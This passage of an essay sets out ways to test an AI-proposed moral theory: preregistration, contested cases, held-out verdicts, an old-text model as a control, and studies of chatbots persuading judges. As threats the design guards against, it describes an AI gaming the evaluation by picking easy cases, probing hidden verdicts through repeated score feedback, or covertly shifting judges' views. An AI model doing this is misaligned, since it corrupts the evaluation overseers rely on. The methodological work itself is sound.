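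Readers may also fill gaps in the page with their own intuitions. To detect this, testers can give some readers an altered copy with one principle reversed. For example, if the real page makes harm easier to justify when the victim consents, the altered copy makes it harder. If readers are following the page they were given, the two groups should reach different verdicts on cases that involve consent. If the groups reach the same verdicts, those verdicts probably come from the readers' own intuitions.

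The researchers then preregister the page and its verdicts, and nobody may change either afterwards. They do the same for the rival theories, which might include a simple form of utilitarianism and a version of Ross's duties with fixed weights. People who believe in the rivals should write those pages, since the AI or its developers might state them badly.

Only cases on which the theories disagree can separate them. An AI that chose its own test could do well by picking cases that everybody finds easy. Suppose that 90 of 100 cases are as clear as a case of torture for fun, and that the AI's theory is right about seven of the other ten while its rival is right about three. The theories score 97 and 93, so both look excellent, even though the AI's theory is right more than twice as often on the contested cases. Testers should therefore find all the cases on which the frozen pages disagree,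 perhaps 90 of the 324, and draw the test from those. The AI may suggest further cases on which it expects to win, as long as the rival's defenders may suggest just as many.

### Collecting slow verdicts

The judges must not have seen any of the theories. Each judge follows a reflection procedure that the researchers fixed beforehand, and different judges see the cases in different orders.

Researchers could try to predict slow verdicts from quick ones, which take less time to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt, though not with moral cases. The researchers asked volunteers to judge, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and whether statements by American politicians were true. On estimation questions like the one about the whale, people gave a probability within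 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. Over 800 people made about 25,000 judgements. The researchers then hid some of the slow judgements and tried to predict them.

The results were modest. The researchers scored each method by its average squared error, so lower scores were better. On the estimation questions, guessing 50 per cent every time scored 0.138. The best method scored 0.098 when it could learn from all the slow judgements outside the test set, and 0.112 when it had only about 3 per cent of those and relied mainly on quick ones. On the political statements, no method that lacked the true answers did much better than guessing 50 per cent.

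Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data were poorly suited to such predictions. The slow judgements were too similar to the quick ones, and real differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the methods also learned little from the wording of the questions. One of the two best methods ignored the wording altogether and relied on other people's judgements of the same question, so it could not have predicted judgements of a question that nobody had answered. A moral theory has to make predictions about such questions, because its readers derive a verdict from the description of the case alone.

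Evans and colleagues recommend using tasks where extra thought makes more difference, giving people practice questions, and collecting many more answers from each person. These changes would also help in testing a moral theory. But quick verdicts cannot replace slow ones in such a test, because quick verdicts are misleading in exactly the cases where reflection changes people's minds.

On the political statements, a method given information about which statements were true predicted people's slow judgements better than any method without it (an error of 0.112 compared with 0.123). People's judgements evidently depended on the truth to some extent. We can't run this comparison on moral verdicts because we have no list of the correct ones.

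### Twenty-eight out of forty

Suppose the test contains 40 cases on which the AI's theory and one rival disagree. The majority of judges side with the AI's theory on 28 and with the rival on 12. Before the test, the researchers wrote down two hypotheses. According to one, neither theory has an advantage, so each case is equally likely to go either way. According to the other, the AI's theory will match the judges on 70 per cent of such cases. The result favours the second hypothesis by

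(0.7^28 × 0.3^12) / 0.5^40 ≈ 27 to 1.

The test could easily have gone the other way, as the ratios for other results show:

| Cases matched, out of 40 | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 20 | Even odds, by about 33 to 1 |
| 24 | Neither, to any useful extent |
| 28 | 70 per cent success, by about 27 to 1 |
| 32 | 70 per cent success, by about 800 to 1 |

The researchers must choose the figure of 70 per cent before the test. Here it happens to equal the proportion they observed, so no other figure would have fitted the results as well. If they had predicted only that the AI's theory would be right more than half the time, and had treated every success rate from 50 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the ratio would be about 9.5 to 1.

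The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when many of them come from one recipe. At worst, the 40 cases might be ten dilemmas in four versions each. If all four versions of a dilemma had the same result, the AI's theory would have won seven dilemmas out of ten, and the ratio would fall to 2.3 to 1. Using several recipes reduces this problem, and the researchers can treat each group of similar cases as one when they calculate the score.

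A ratio of 27 to 1 also does not mean that the second hypothesis is 27 times as likely to be true. If we had given it only a 1 per cent chance at first, we should now give it about 21 per cent.

Such a win teaches us nothing about the cases where the two theories agree, and the judges may reject their shared verdict in those cases. A third theory might have matched the judges' verdicts in 35 of the 40 cases, and the judges may share a mistake.

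### Verdicts in the training data

An AI's theory may predict verdicts well because those verdicts were in its training data. Using new, unpublished cases rules this out. But current language models are also trained on an enormous amount of text about what people think of killing, lying and breaking promises, and the principles an AI proposes may just summarise this. Each verdict on a new case would then be use-novel, even though the general pattern behind the verdicts was already in the training data.

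A model trained only on old text offers a partial control. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text published before 1931, from sources such as books, newspapers, scientific journals and court decisions. Philippa Foot published her trolley case in 1967, so Talkie's training text should not contain any trolley cases. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930 is not a good substitute because, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*, this does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

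Talkie would be most useful on questions where opinion has changed. A 1936 opinion poll, for example, asked people whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Suppose Talkie wrote a page of principles implying that she may do so, and those principles also matched today's reflective verdicts on a dozen other questions where most of Talkie's training text supported the opposite view. Talkie could hardly have produced those principles by summarising popular opinion.

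However, Talkie's training data accidentally includes some later text. Levine and colleagues found that it can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used current models to train it to hold a conversation. One of Anthropic's Claude models graded its answers during this training, and an earlier version of Talkie ended up writing in the style of online lists. Claude might therefore have influenced any moral theory that Talkie proposes.

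Talkie may also be too weak to write a good moral theory. When Levine and colleagues tested whether their old-text models could learn programming from a few examples, every correct answer was either one simple line of code or a small change to an example. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at writing passages to fit a historical context, but its conversational version struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares Talkie with several other historical models, all smaller, whose training text ends at various dates from 1875 onwards. Levine and colleagues estimate that there is enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

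Researchers could separate the effect of the old text from the effect of a weak model by comparing Talkie with what Levine and colleagues call its "modern twin", which has the same design and used the same amount of computation but learned from the web. If the two models' theories predicted today's verdicts equally well, modern moral opinion in the training data would not explain the twin's success. If the twin's theory did better, the explanation would be less clear, because the twin also does better than Talkie on ordinary tests, even without the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The many scanning errors in the old texts may be part of the reason. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in the date its training text ends.

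Even a perfect version of Talkie would have been trained on Kant, Mill and a century of newspaper editorials, so its morality would still draw on earlier moral thought. The control can show that a theory did not depend on *recent* verdicts, which is useful mainly where recent verdicts differ from older ones.

### Judges who have talked to the AI

An AI could also succeed by changing the judges' minds. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. The first time, they answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots before answering. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from utilitarianism. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

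Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Immediately after the conversations, the group with the utilitarian chatbot had stronger utilitarian inclinations than the other group by 0.98 standard deviations, a large difference. Two weeks later the difference was still 0.73. If these people had then judged a moral theory proposed by their chatbot, the theory would have had an unfair advantage.

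Even if the AI never discussed the test cases, it could still influence people's verdicts on them. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked 274 Americans about eleven public policies that the chatbots had not been programmed to promote, such as compulsory organ donation. The chatbot that argued from rules strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, which appeared to lower their support for ten of the policies.

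Changing people's minds is not evidence that an argument is right. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people about Switch and Footbridge, then showed each person an argument by ChatGPT against the answer they had just given. About 32 per cent reversed their verdict on Switch and 37 per cent on Footbridge. Some would probably have changed their verdicts without any argument, since people's ratings of such dilemmas are unstable, and the study had no comparison group. Since ChatGPT argued for whichever side the person had rejected, its success cannot be evidence for either side. Tamura and colleagues also found that people were more likely to reverse their verdicts when they had been less confident or had found the case difficult, and rival theories are likely to disagree about many such cases.

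Judges may not notice that a chatbot has influenced their verdicts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their verdicts and others with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. Yet people did not realise that it was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two chatbots equally convincing. Persuasive arguments may also be inaccurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a study in which chatbots changed people's political views most when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but the more information they included, the less accurate it tended to be.

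During a test, judges should read nothing that the AI has written. People must write the cases and arguments that the judges consider, and the judges must agree not to consult a chatbot until they have given their final verdicts. The AI's earlier influence is harder to deal with, because if millions of people already ask it for advice, some of its moral views may have reached the judges years before the test.

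Old verdicts would avoid this influence, but the AI may have read any that were published. Researchers could instead collect reflective verdicts now, keep them off the internet, and use them to test models that nobody has trained yet. Those models could not have influenced the judges or read their answers, though earlier models might have influenced both the judges and the new models. The verdicts would also slowly go out of date.

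### Second attempts

Held-out cases stop being a fair test if the AI can keep revising its theory and retesting it on the same cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features and a random label, so no method could really predict the labels more than half the time. An imaginary analyst picked 500 features that seemed to predict the labels in both sets and combined them into one rule. When she checked the rule on the same held-out examples, it was right on over 63 per cent of them. She had already used those examples to choose the features, so they could no longer show whether the features worked.

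A moral theory could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the AI learns its total score after each attempt and may then revise its page. It can add an exception that changes its verdict on one case, then infer the judges' verdict on that case from whether the total rises or falls. After about 40 attempts it will know all 40 answers without having been shown any of them.

Repeated attempts are a problem even if the AI learns nothing from them. A theory with no real advantage has about a 0.8 per cent chance of matching 28 or more of 40 verdicts by luck. If the AI submits a hundred such theories, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is about 57 per cent.

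The safest remedy is to use new cases and new verdicts for every attempt. Where this is impractical, Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the analyst learns. In their method, a program controls access to the held-out data. If a result from the training data also holds there, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If not, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. In their simulation, this prevented the false result of 63 per cent.

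An ethicist could use a simpler version, in which a referee keeps the verdicts secret, sets a pass mark of 28 and tells the AI only whether each page has passed. The AI gets at most ten attempts and must stop if it passes. During the test, the AI learns only that its earlier pages failed, so its ten attempts are no better than ten pages written in advance. If none of the pages has a real advantage, the chance that any of the ten passes is at most about 8 per cent. A longer test with the same percentage pass mark would make this chance much smaller.

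Once the researchers publish the cases and verdicts, later models may be trained on them, so each set of cases can test theories from only one generation of models.

### When the theory and the judges disagree

The AI's theory failed on 12 of the 40 cases. As Duhem's argument about testing in bundles would suggest, we can't tell from a failure alone whether the theory is false, the judges are mistaken, or the five readers misapplied the page.

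If the readers applied it correctly and the only possible verdicts are "permitted" and "wrong", either the theory or the majority of judges is right about the case. Suppose that before the test we gave the theory a 0.8 chance of being right about each case and the judges a 0.9 chance, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the theory is right is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

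If people often go wrong on this kind of case, and we therefore give the judges only a 0.7 chance of being right, the probability rises to 0.63. What we should conclude from a failure therefore depends on how much we trusted the judges before the test. We could easily lower that trust after a favourite theory fails, so researchers should record in advance which kinds of verdict they trust less, and why.

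Along with its page, the AI might register a list of cases on which it expects the judges to be wrong, with a reason for each that someone can check. For example, it might predict that judges will refuse to let one person go blind to cure an enormous number of headaches, because they cannot imagine such numbers. It should then predict that more of them will accept the trade after an exercise that helps them grasp large numbers. If the exercise makes no difference, the AI's explanation of their error has failed too. If it does, we have some reason to discount the original verdicts, but we still need an argument that the theory's own verdict is correct.

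The pattern of failures may be more informative than their number. If 10 of the 12 involve promises, the page probably gives promises too little weight. If they are scattered, and the judges were almost evenly divided on each, noise may account for many of them. The AI may revise its page in either case, but the revised page is a new theory and must be tested on new cases.

### Predicting a change of mind

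A theory is especially hard to test if it predicts that people will reject its verdicts now but accept them after hearing an argument. We shouldn't dismiss such theories, because people often rejected the views of moral reformers whom later generations vindicated. But we have also seen that people readily change their minds after hearing an argument for either side.

Suppose the AI's page implies that the bystander in Switch may not turn the trolley. The AI admits that most people disagree, but predicts that they will change their minds once they hear Thomson's 2008 argument that a bystander who would not sacrifice himself cannot decently sacrifice the workman. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing the judges into three groups. The first hears Thomson's argument, the second hears it along with Shaver's reply about the blackened toenail, and the third hears an equally polished argument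 for the same conclusion that contains a serious mistake. All the judges give their verdicts two weeks later.

The AI's prediction deserves real credit only if approval of turning the trolley is also low among people who heard the reply to Thomson's argument, and the faulty argument has much less effect. Suppose 80 per cent of people approve at first and, as the AI predicted, only 45 per cent of the first group still do at the end. If approval is 75 per cent in the group that also heard the reply, Thomson's argument seems to have worked mainly because nobody had answered it. If approval falls to 45 per cent in the group that heard the faulty argument, people may be responding to good writing.

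This comparison is not perfectly neutral, because someone has to decide which reply is best and which argument is faulty, and philosophers may disagree about both. Defenders of each theory should therefore choose their own arguments and replies, and researchers should choose a faulty argument whose mistake both sides recognise. The AI must also say in advance how many people will change their minds and by when, so that it cannot excuse a failed prediction by claiming that people need to hear the arguments again.

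The AI might instead predict what most people will think in ten years, without specifying any argument. This would be a risky prediction if the AI had no influence on the outcome. But if much of the population asks it for moral advice in that time, it may cause the change it predicted. Researchers would then need to check whether people who had little contact with it, directly or through others, had changed their minds as well.
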